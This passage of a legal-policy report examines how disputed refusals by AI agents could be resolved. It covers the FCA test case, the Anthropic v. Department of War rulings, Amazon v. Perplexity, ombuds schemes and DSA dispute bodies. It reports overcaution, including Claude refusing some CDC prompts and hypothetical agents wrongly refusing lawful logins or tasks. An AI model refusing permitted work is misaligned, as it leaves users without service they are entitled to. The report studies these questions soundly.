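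The case moved quickly. The FCA announced its plan on 1 May 2020 (WTW, *FCA test case on business interruption cover for Covid-19 claims*) and started the claim on 9 June (Brick Court Chambers, *Supreme Court clarifies the scope and effect of business interruption policies*, 2021). A week later, a judge accepted it into the scheme and set the trial for 20 July (Fountain Court, *Test case concerning Covid-19 business interruption claims becomes the first case*, 2020). The High Court gave judgment on 15 September, 98 days after the claim began.

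Both sides then appealed to the Supreme Court, skipping the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court (2021) heard the case from 16 to 19 November 2020 and gave final judgment on 15 January 2021, just over seven months after the claim was made.

An ordinary English case takes much longer to reach trial than the test case, which took about six weeks. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* reports that in early 2026 the median county court claim above the small-claims level took 54.3 weeks. The comparison is rough, because county court cases have less money and urgency behind them than a national regulator's case had in a pandemic.

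The parties probably saved the most time by choosing the policy wordings together, which let the judges concentrate on what 28 clauses meant instead of hearing evidence about thousands of closed restaurants and shops. The policyholders also had a public body to argue for them, with expert lawyers no single restaurant could have afforded.

The High Court found that 12 of the 21 policy types provided cover, and the Supreme Court added two more. The insurers still had to work out how much they owed under each policy. The FCA told policyholders who remained unhappy that they might be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The judgments bound only the insurers that had agreed to take part, according to CMS's *Business Interruption Insurance and Covid-19*. The FCA expected other insurers to treat them as "persuasive guidance" on similar policies.

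*The FCA test case and collective justice*, by the law firm Hausfeld, welcomes the trend toward collective cases but argues that individuals need a way to be heard if they are to feel that they have received justice. A policyholder whose policy had unusual wording, or who had an argument the FCA chose not to make, had little influence over a case that might decide her claim.

A consumer regulator and several large retailers could bring a similar case about AI agents, selecting a sample of terms of service and asking the court whether a customer's agent may log in under each one. But the scheme covers only financial markets, and retailers might not consent. The eight insurers had reason to take part because they already faced thousands of claims and would have had to fight many of them anyway, while a retailer whose terms keep most agents away has less reason to want an answer.

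### When the ruling comes too late

The policyholders could wait because an insurer that owed them money in April 2020 still owed it the following January, although some businesses may have failed in the meantime. The customer needs her prices this week, so even the two-week trial over basketball would have been too slow for her. No court procedure described here would be fast enough for a task due in a few days.

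In federal court, a customer with a single task may never get the ruling that is usually expected to settle the next case. The controversy has to last until judgment, so if she no longer needs the prices, the judge will usually dismiss the case as moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur between the same parties. This exception helps a business that checks prices every week much more than a shopper who wanted them once.

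The retailer can also end the case by promising not to sue the customer. In *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.* (2013), a small shoe company sought a ruling that Nike's trademark was invalid. Nike promised never to sue it over its existing shoes or similar ones, and the Supreme Court held that no controversy remained. A retailer that expected to lose could do the same. The customer would get her price list, but other customers still wouldn't know whether the logins were lawful.

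Even if a court rules, other courts may not have to follow its decision. A federal trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. A federal appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its region, but getting one means paying for an appeal and waiting longer.

A precedent can still be worth waiting for. A customer in California whose agent refuses to log in today can cite the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling, which cost her nothing, though its narrow wording may not cover her case. The insurance judgment had effects beyond the pandemic. The insurers had relied heavily on a 2010 decision that limited payouts after a hurricane. The UK Supreme Court held that the decision was wrong, so the FCA expects policies to cover more losses from storms and floods. A deployer with thousands of similar tasks, or a regulator acting for the deployer's customers, could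 reasonably pay for a ruling like that.

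## Two court disputes over AI agents in 2026

Two large disputes about AI agents reached American appeals courts in 2026. The AI company Anthropic sued the US military, which had blacklisted it for refusing to permit two uses of its model, Claude. Amazon sued Perplexity to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. Nobody in either case asked a judge whether an agent had been right to refuse a task, but both cases show how courts handle related questions, and how quickly.

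### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to an internal platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the Department use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

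Anthropic's objections were mostly about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The company also thought that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which came close to conceding that some of this surveillance would be lawful. Anthropic's limits were therefore a company policy stricter than the law. The customer's agent, by contrast, stopped at the retailer's login page because it thought that going further might be a crime.

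The Department objected to a supplier having a veto over it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that his other vendors would never have one. An "all lawful uses" term would presumably have let the Department's own officials decide, at least at first, whether a use was lawful.

The two sides discussed a way to handle exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A phone call could produce an answer in minutes, far faster than a regulator or a court, but the answer would have come from the developer rather than an external channel. Michael later cited the idea as evidence that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations.

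### Claude's own refusals

Anthropic, rather than the model, did most of the refusing in this case. The two limits were contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Department used the military version of Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract.

The court record describes some refusals by Claude itself. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of this and worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The judge found nothing to suggest that the CDC blamed anyone for the refusals or disliked the solution.

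Her order does not describe the prompts or Claude's reasons, so it is unclear whether Claude refused on legal grounds. The developer fixed the problem without involving a regulator or a court, and many refusals that trouble a large customer probably end the same way. The government still cited the episode in court as one reason it no longer trusted Anthropic.

### The designation of 3 March

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If the company did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

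The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined under two statutes that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the military's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on security risks in federal purchasing. Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the § 3252 designation while he was still negotiating the contract. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

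On 9 March, Anthropic went to the federal trial court in San Francisco to challenge the § 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February. The same day, it challenged the § 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In the text reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found the government's measures "likely unlawful" and suspended them while the case continued. The Department remained free to stop using Claude and move to another supplier. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

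On 27 August, Lin decided the merits without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the measures. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the disagreement became public, even though the two limits had been in force for two years while the Department gave Anthropic security clearances and praised its work.

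She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before blacklisting it. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. A reply could have corrected the mistake before the designation.

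The § 3252 designation also failed on the wording of the statute, and Hegseth had skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one. The Department's rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who headed research and engineering, supplied it instead.

Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. But she found that Anthropic was entitled to declaratory relief, cancellation of the designation and a permanent injunction. As in March, the Department could still lawfully end its contracts with the company.

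### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic filed an emergency motion asking the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation or at least to expedite the case. In the court's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the three judges, at first unanimous, refused to suspend it. They saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

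The appeals court agreed to expedite the case and heard it on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

On 25 September, the court ruled for the Department by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the majority's central holding was that Anthropic, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, was "manipulating" the design and operation of a product, which is one of the risks § 4713 covers.

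ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions." The majority thought the statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

One practical argument for that view is that if a model stops working during a military operation, the people relying on it are in the same danger whether or not its developer meant well. Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

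The Department also had an argument about who should decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But in a statement AFPI published after her August ruling, he argued that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations, and that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Dan Hendrycks makes a similar point about interpreting law, though in this case those officials also wanted to use the model.

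Anthropic answered that the Department could protect itself by ordinary means, since it tested each new version of Claude before using it, controlled when new versions were installed, and could buy from another company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The majority nevertheless accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break rather than slowly review each system that used Claude.

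Henderson's dissent was about the statute's wording. Section 4713 lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" before "or otherwise manipulate." Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, so she would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions that officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

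Her warning seems justified. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, which might also count as a supply chain risk because it could deny the government access. The majority would presumably rely on officials to use the power sensibly and on courts to catch the worst abuses, but judges who defer heavily on national security may not catch many of them.

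Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by either the same panel or all the court's active judges. It complained that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending at that point.

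### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from how the two statutes define "supply chain risk." Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system. Under § 4713, the risk can come from "any person," and the definition uses "manipulate" where § 3252 uses "subvert."

Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary of the United States by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term. She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The D.C. Circuit's majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. It agreed that words such as "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostile intent, but it found that § 4713 doesn't require such intent. On the majority's reading, a company can manipulate a product's design even if it is honest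 about how it designs the product.

So the rulings on the two designations do not formally conflict. After 25 September, the Department could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Lin's ruling still blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors drop Anthropic altogether.

The judges also disagreed about the Constitution, so the wording of the statutes only partly explains their different rulings. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The majority in Washington found that the contract dispute was the reason. In April, the court had already traced the § 4713 determination to Anthropic's refusal, as extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) show.

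Both courts knew that the Department had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticized it in public. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this as a sign that the Department had not retaliated. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that officials willing to sign a contract with the company could hardly have believed it was a saboteur, so they must have wanted to punish it publicly.

The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August, which required notice before the government labeled a firm a "Chinese military company." Five weeks later, the majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough for Anthropic because the Department needed to act quickly.

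This disagreement may partly reflect what each court had to review. Lin reviewed a designation and the announcements of 27 February, which contained the most hostile language and the broadest penalties. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 designation. Still, the two courts looked at events from much the same few weeks and disagreed about why the government had acted, a disagreement that more careful drafting of the statutes would not have prevented.

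### Whether the refused uses were lawful

Neither court decided whether it would be lawful to use Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. None of the claims before Lin required an answer, because they concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic: retaliation, lack of notice, the limits of § 3252, the agencies' power to impose sanctions and the president's authority.

One incident could have raised the issue. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic had not tried to stop this use, and Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to it. The judge had no reason to examine the operation itself.

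The D.C. Circuit didn't decide the question either. When Katsas referred to functions that the Department "deems contractually authorized and necessary," he was describing the Department's view, not ruling that the functions are lawful.

But the D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Department exclude a supplier for training its model to refuse, even if the supplier's motives are good. This creates a problem for law-following AI, since O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents, especially those working for government, to refuse illegal orders. A developer that trained an agent to do so would also be encoding restrictions that stop it from performing certain tasks.

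A court might distinguish the two cases, because a department has no legitimate need for illegal functions and Katsas was writing about authorized ones. But the agent would sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, which is what the Department says it fears. A developer that wants to sell to the military now has a commercial reason to make its agent less willing to refuse in doubtful cases. Legislation protecting suppliers whose agents refuse illegal orders would reduce that pressure.

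### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's case came closer to the question a disputed refusal raises, because the judges had to apply a statute to an agent's actions. The statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, required Amazon to show that Perplexity was accessing its computers without authorization.

*Power Ventures* gave Amazon a strong argument, and in March 2026 the trial court barred the agent from Amazon's site. That argument depends on the company behind the agent being the one that accesses the site. In August, the Ninth Circuit held that the shopper was the one accessing it and lifted the ban.

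An agent deciding whether to log in could learn something from the ruling, because it concerned that act. But the court interpreted only the word "access," and Amazon can still regulate shoppers through its terms of service. No shopper was a party, so the judges did not settle whether a shopper breaks the law by sending an agent after the retailer has objected. They were also reviewing only a temporary ban, so Amazon's suit could still end differently on fuller facts.

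Suppose an agent had refused in April to log in to Amazon because a federal judge had just barred a similar agent. That would have been a cautious and reasonable reading of the law, but its main basis was gone by the end of August. A customer who complained about the refusal in April could have been right, but no court would have confirmed it for months.

### How long the courts took

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the D.C. Circuit's list of filings, makes it possible to count that court's time to the day. This table counts from the filing of each suit:

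| | Anthropic in California | Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Amazon v. Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | 9 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 | November 2025 |
| First order on interim relief | 17 days: measures suspended | 30 days: suspension refused | about 4 months: agent barred |
| Trial court's ruling on the merits | 171 days | none, because the case began in the appeals court | none by the time of the appeal |
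| Appellate ruling | none, because the appeal was paused | 200 days | about 9 months, on the temporary ban only |

Anthropic's figures are ten days longer if the count starts with the announcements of 27 February. The disagreement began even earlier. According to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, the Department first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, about a year before the D.C. Circuit's decision. Amazon had also been asking Perplexity to stop before suing.

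These are quick results for federal litigation, in which the median civil trial starts almost three years after filing. They also show that a judge can act within weeks when a party faces serious and immediate harm. But an early order mostly preserves or restores the earlier situation while the case continues. It rests on a prediction of who will win, and in Amazon's case the appeals court rejected that prediction.

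Two cases cannot show how long a typical dispute over an agent would take, and these two are unusual. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and outsiders filed fifteen briefs in the D.C. Circuit. Courts move faster for parties with that much at stake. A customer who wants a price list could not afford such a case, and a judge would not treat it as urgent. The cases also do not show how often courts reach the right answer, since judges who looked at the same events disagreed.

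Both companies also sued over something that had already happened, Amazon over logins and Anthropic over penalties the government had announced. Anthropic could hardly have sued during the negotiations, because both sides accepted that the Department could buy its AI elsewhere, which left little for a judge to decide.

If Anthropic had accepted the Department's term, a court might later have had to rule on whether a particular use was legal. Suppose the contract allowed "all lawful uses" and Claude refused to analyze a set of Americans' phone records. The Department could say Anthropic had broken the contract, and Anthropic could reply that the analysis was illegal. A judge would then have to decide whether it was, though much of the evidence would probably be classified.

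## Complaining to an ombuds office or dispute settlement body

Anthropic and Amazon could afford to go to court, but the customer with the unfinished price list needs something cheaper. Ombuds offices and dispute settlement bodies handle complaints of about that size. They usually charge her nothing or a small fee, and she doesn't need a lawyer. But their answers often aren't binding and may not be about the law at all.

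### Three kinds of ombuds office

A public ombuds office investigates complaints about government bodies, while an industry scheme deals with customers' complaints about private firms. Some organizations also have an ombuds office of their own. The table gives an example of each:

| | European Ombudsman (public) | UK Financial Ombudsman Service (industry) | Office inside an organization |
|---|---|---|---|
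| Who may complain | EU citizens, residents and organizations | Consumers and small businesses | Usually staff, sometimes students or customers |
| Complain to the body or firm first? | Yes | Yes, and the firm usually has eight weeks to answer | Usually not |
| Standard | Good administration, which includes obeying the law | What is fair and reasonable in the circumstances | The organization's own rules, and fairness |
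| Does the result bind? | No | Yes, on the firm, if the complainant accepts it | No |

A public ombuds office can help when a government body uses the agent. Suppose an EU agency's AI agent refuses to send a researcher a document on the grounds that data protection law forbids it. After raising the matter with the agency, she can complain to the European Ombudsman. Her complaint would be about the agency, so the agent's lack of legal personality would not matter. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) reports 3,490 complaints that year and attributes part of the increase to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people who want help with the EU administration.

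An in-house ombuds office may be the quickest place to complain. If a hospital's agent refuses to pass records from one ward to another, a nurse could tell the hospital's ombuds officer, who could talk to the legal department and perhaps have the agent's instructions changed within days. This channel is internal because the hospital is the agent's principal and employs the officer.

The customer would need an industry scheme. At the Financial Ombudsman Service, the ombudsman takes account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice, but doesn't have to decide as a court would. The English Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2008, in a case brought by the financial advisers Heather Moor & Edgecomb. An ombudsman may make an award that a judge would not, as long as they have considered the law and explain why the award is fair.

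Most EU bodies that settle consumer disputes out of court cannot impose a decision on a firm. *Average resolution rate of disputes referred to ADR entities* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024) covers about 430 of these bodies. The outcome is non-binding in about 64 percent of them, binds both sides in 20 percent, and binds only the trader in the rest.

### The price list before an ombudsman

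No industry scheme for AI agents is known to exist, but suppose the deployer had joined one modelled on the Financial Ombudsman Service. The customer first complains to the deployer, which replies within eight weeks that the agent was right to be careful because the retailer's terms forbid automated access.

She then takes the complaint to the ombudsman, whose staff collect her conversation with the agent, the agent's log and the advertisement that persuaded her to subscribe. The advertisement promised price checks at any shop where she had an account. The ombudsman decides that the deployer should have warned her about shops that forbid automated access, and orders it to refund three months of her subscription.

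The customer has won, but nobody has decided whether the login is lawful. A refund would be just as fair if the login were a crime, because the deployer would then have advertised a service it could not lawfully provide. The ombudsman could also have rejected her complaint because the agent's caution was reasonable given the information it had, even if the login was lawful. Either way, the deployer would not know what the agent should do next time, and the retailer, which took no part, could still sue.

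A fairness standard is more useful when the refusal comes from company policy. A court ruling that the login is legal would not help her much in that case, but an ombudsman can ask whether the deployer disclosed the policy, applied it consistently and told her in time to copy the prices by hand.

### How settlement works under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, independent bodies already review platform decisions on a large scale, and software makes many of those decisions. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, allows users to take disputes with platforms such as Facebook to these bodies, which must be certified. A user can challenge the removal of her post or the closure of her account, and someone who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up.

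The user chooses a certified body that covers the platform, the subject and her language. It is unclear whether she must first use the platform's own complaints process. *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of RTR, an Austrian regulator that runs one of the bodies, describes this as a requirement. But *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes a right to bring disputes over platform decisions in general, "including" complaints that the internal process has not resolved.

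The body checks that it can take the case, then asks the platform to provide the content and comment on the case. Some disputes end there because the platform reverses its decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that this happened in 35.8 percent of the cases completed in 2025 at User Rights, a certified body in Berlin. The share was more than half for one platform and around 2 percent for another.

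If the platform stands by its decision, the dispute settlement body issues its own. *Out of court dispute resolution bodies*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a time limit of 90 days from receipt of the complaint, with up to 90 more for very complex disputes. The platform pays the body a fee that must not exceed the body's costs, and the user pays nothing or a nominal amount. *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, by the Czech regulator CTU, adds that a platform that loses must reimburse the user's fees and reasonable costs. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

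The decision doesn't bind either side, though the platform must engage with the process in good faith. The user can go to court at any time.

Much of this work concerns company rules rather than the law. The largest body to publish figures, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights, and does not accept disputes about illegal content. RTR can consider both legality and the platform's terms. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. A user can therefore get her post restored without anyone deciding whether it was legal.

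### How many cases, and who wins

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The figures for User Rights and RTR are for the calendar year 2025:

| | Appeals Centre Europe | User Rights | RTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | more than 24,000 | 8,749 | 1,004 |
| Not accepted | nearly half | 4,281 | 82 |
| Found against the platform, all decisions | 88% | 84.4% | not published |
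| Found against the platform after reviewing the substance | 59% | 72.1% | not published |

The User Rights figures come from Eder and colleagues. Some of them work at User Rights and the others at Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms, so all of them have some interest in the system's success.

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, and RTR took 43 days when it could reach the platform. Both are within the 90-day limit and much faster than an ordinary lawsuit, but still too slow for the price list.

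The gap between the last two rows comes mostly from default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions but examined the content in only 2,907, overturning the platform in 1,714 and agreeing with it in 1,193. In the other 7,378, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. A default decision is not evidence that the platform moderated the post wrongly.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

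People who think a decision was right rarely complain about it, so the cases that reach a settlement body contain a far higher share of mistakes than all the platform's decisions taken together. Even the 59 percent figure therefore does not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong.

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Complaints come from one in ten of the 10,000 people it treated wrongly and one in a thousand of the others, so the settlement body receives 1,000 justified complaints and 990 unjustified ones. A body that never made a mistake would overturn about half of the decisions it reviewed, even though the platform was right 99 percent of the time.

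Campaign groups also influence which cases reach Appeals Centre Europe. About half of the platform decisions it reviewed in substance were decisions to leave up posts that had been reported as hate speech. Three anti-hate-speech organizations supplied more than 1,000 of the cases it reviewed, and it overturned the platform in 68 percent of those. These groups look for posts that break the rules, so a high rate is to be expected.

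The platforms' own figures also provide little information about decisions nobody appealed. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions inside the platforms over two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

The same caution would apply to an overturn rate for disputed refusals by AI agents. Customers would complain about refusals that left them worse off, but rarely report an agent that broke the law for their benefit. To estimate how often agents wrongly refuse, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of refusals, including ones the customer accepted.

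The figures are better evidence that outside reviewers can find mistakes that a company's own process missed. Reviewers also find problems with the reasons people are given. RTR describes cases in which a platform told a user that it had closed an account for spam or impersonation, then told RTR that the closure was correct but the real ground was hate speech. RTR suspects that algorithms sometimes react too quickly to certain words. A customer refused by an AI agent can also be given the wrong reason.

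### When the platform sends nothing or ignores the result

Appeals Centre Europe waits 30 days for the platform to send the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it, the Centre may use the user's link to view a post that is still online. When it can't do that, it may decide for the user by default.

Disputes about closed accounts are the hardest to review, because there is often nothing left online. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes of this kind. Some platforms told Appeals Centre Europe that they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. Across all platforms, the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 account closures and overturned about a third. Nobody can tell whether the other closures would have been overturned more or less often, because the platforms determined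 which files the reviewers saw.

A platform may also have a legitimate reason for withholding a file. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that YouTube blamed a lack of privacy safeguards at Appeals Centre Europe. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content. An AI deployer could make the same objection about an agent's log, which might contain passwords or other people's messages. A scheme for agents should therefore settle its data-sharing rules before it opens.

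Platforms often don't carry out decisions in the complainant's favour. Appeals Centre Europe sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' complaints and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. User Rights, which asks platforms what they did, has more complete figures. In 64.9 percent of its cases, the content ended up as User Rights had recommended, including cases where it agreed with the platform. The share was close to 90 percent at TikTok but around 13 percent at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7 percent at Meta.

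The Act puts some indirect pressure on the largest platforms to carry out settlement decisions. They must reduce the risks their services create for society, and carrying out these decisions is one of the measures they may use (Council of the EU, 2022). A regulator could treat persistent refusal to cooperate as a breach. But an individual user cannot enforce the decision, and has to start again in court if the platform ignores it.

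*Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, also describes obstacles that arise before a case reaches a settlement body. Some platforms give no reference number for a complaint, and some have no internal complaints procedure. An AI agent could avoid the first problem by giving each refusal a number and saving its log.

### Whether an AI agent's refusal qualifies

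Article 21 of the *Digital Services Act* probably does not cover a refusal by a chatbot or an AI agent. The article is in a section on online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person in private.

The question became more pressing on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules. But it classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The duties for very large search engines are in another section of the Act and mainly concern risks to society as a whole.

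Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function and that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027 and include a risk assessment of its service, which the two lawyers think could cover the chat function as a related system. The assessment might reveal a pattern of mistaken refusals, but it wouldn't give a user an independent decision on the refusal she received.

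A refusal also fits awkwardly into the four kinds of decision that RTR lists as open to challenge by users: restricting information, suspending or ending the service, suspending or closing an account, and cutting off payments. A suspension is more naturally read as stopping the customer from using a service or feature for some time, whereas after the refusal she can still ask the agent for anything else. She could argue that an agent that declines one login has partly suspended its service, but no certified body is known to have ruled on the point.

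The customer might have another route to a settlement body if she lived in the EU and the retailer ran an online marketplace. If her agent logged in and the marketplace closed her account for breaking its terms, she could ask a body like RTR to review the closure. Closed accounts are the most common subject of complaints to RTR, which also received 14 complaints about Amazon in 2025.

She couldn't be sure that the dispute settlement body would accept the case. About half of the disputes that User Rights rejected fell outside Article 21, and the Hungarian body rejected complaints about accounts that platforms had suspended after hackers broke in. A body might also decide that closing an account over automated logins isn't a moderation decision covered by the article. If it took the case, it could find the closure disproportionate and recommend reopening the account, without deciding whether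 the logins broke the anti-hacking law.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review some of its decisions about content on its platforms. In its busier years, the board has chosen a few dozen cases from a very large number of appeals. It publishes long explanations of its decisions that consider Meta's rules and human rights. Meta has committed to following the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it treats the board's advice on general policy as non-binding.

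A few well-explained decisions can be more useful to a developer than thousands of short ones. If a board explained in detail when an agent should accept a customer's password, the developer could apply the reasoning to many other logins. But a board that takes only a few dozen cases a year would not select most appeals, and the customers who made them would get nothing.

Meta also pays for the board through a trust. This makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome decision by withholding money, but the arrangement still depends on Meta's willingness to fund it. Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that Appeals Centre Europe was set up with a grant from the same trust. The centre now operates under a certification system that requires financial independence from platforms, and it often rules against Meta. An AI developer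 could fund a similar board, but the board's view of the law would not bind the retailer or a judge.

### Proposals for an AI ombuds office

Proposals for an AI ombuds office have mostly concerned people harmed by automated decisions, such as a tenant wrongly removed from a housing list by a city's software. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, suggested in 2023 that the UK government explore an AI ombudsman to help people affected by AI. A 2024 bill by Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, would have required an independent service to settle disputes over public authorities' automated decisions. Neither proposal was designed for a customer whose own AI agent refuses a request.

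An office for disputed refusals would need the power to obtain the agent's log, since Appeals Centre Europe could not examine most of its cases without the platforms' files. Its decisions should also bind the deployer, at least on refunds and on how refusals are explained. It would be harder to justify letting the office order an agent to carry out a disputed task on fairness grounds alone, because the order would not necessarily protect the customer from prosecution if her login turned out to be a crime.

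The office could instead send the legal question to a court. Britain's Pensions Ombudsman, who settles complaints about pension schemes, can refer a question of law to the High Court. With a similar power, an AI ombudsman could refund the customer's subscription straight away and ask a judge about the login. It could choose a case that raised the question clearly and represented many others. The customer would not have to pay for a lawsuit over one price list, but the retailer would need a chance to argue its side before the judge answered.

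## Using a standing legal-review service

An ombudsman who refers a legal question to the High Court still has to wait for a judge. A standing legal-review service would shorten the wait, because its lawyers or adjudicators would already be appointed and would have a deadline set before any dispute arose. No such service is known to operate for AI agents. Governments and businesses have for decades used similar arrangements for people, and some of these can produce an answer within a day.

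### The Office of Legal Counsel

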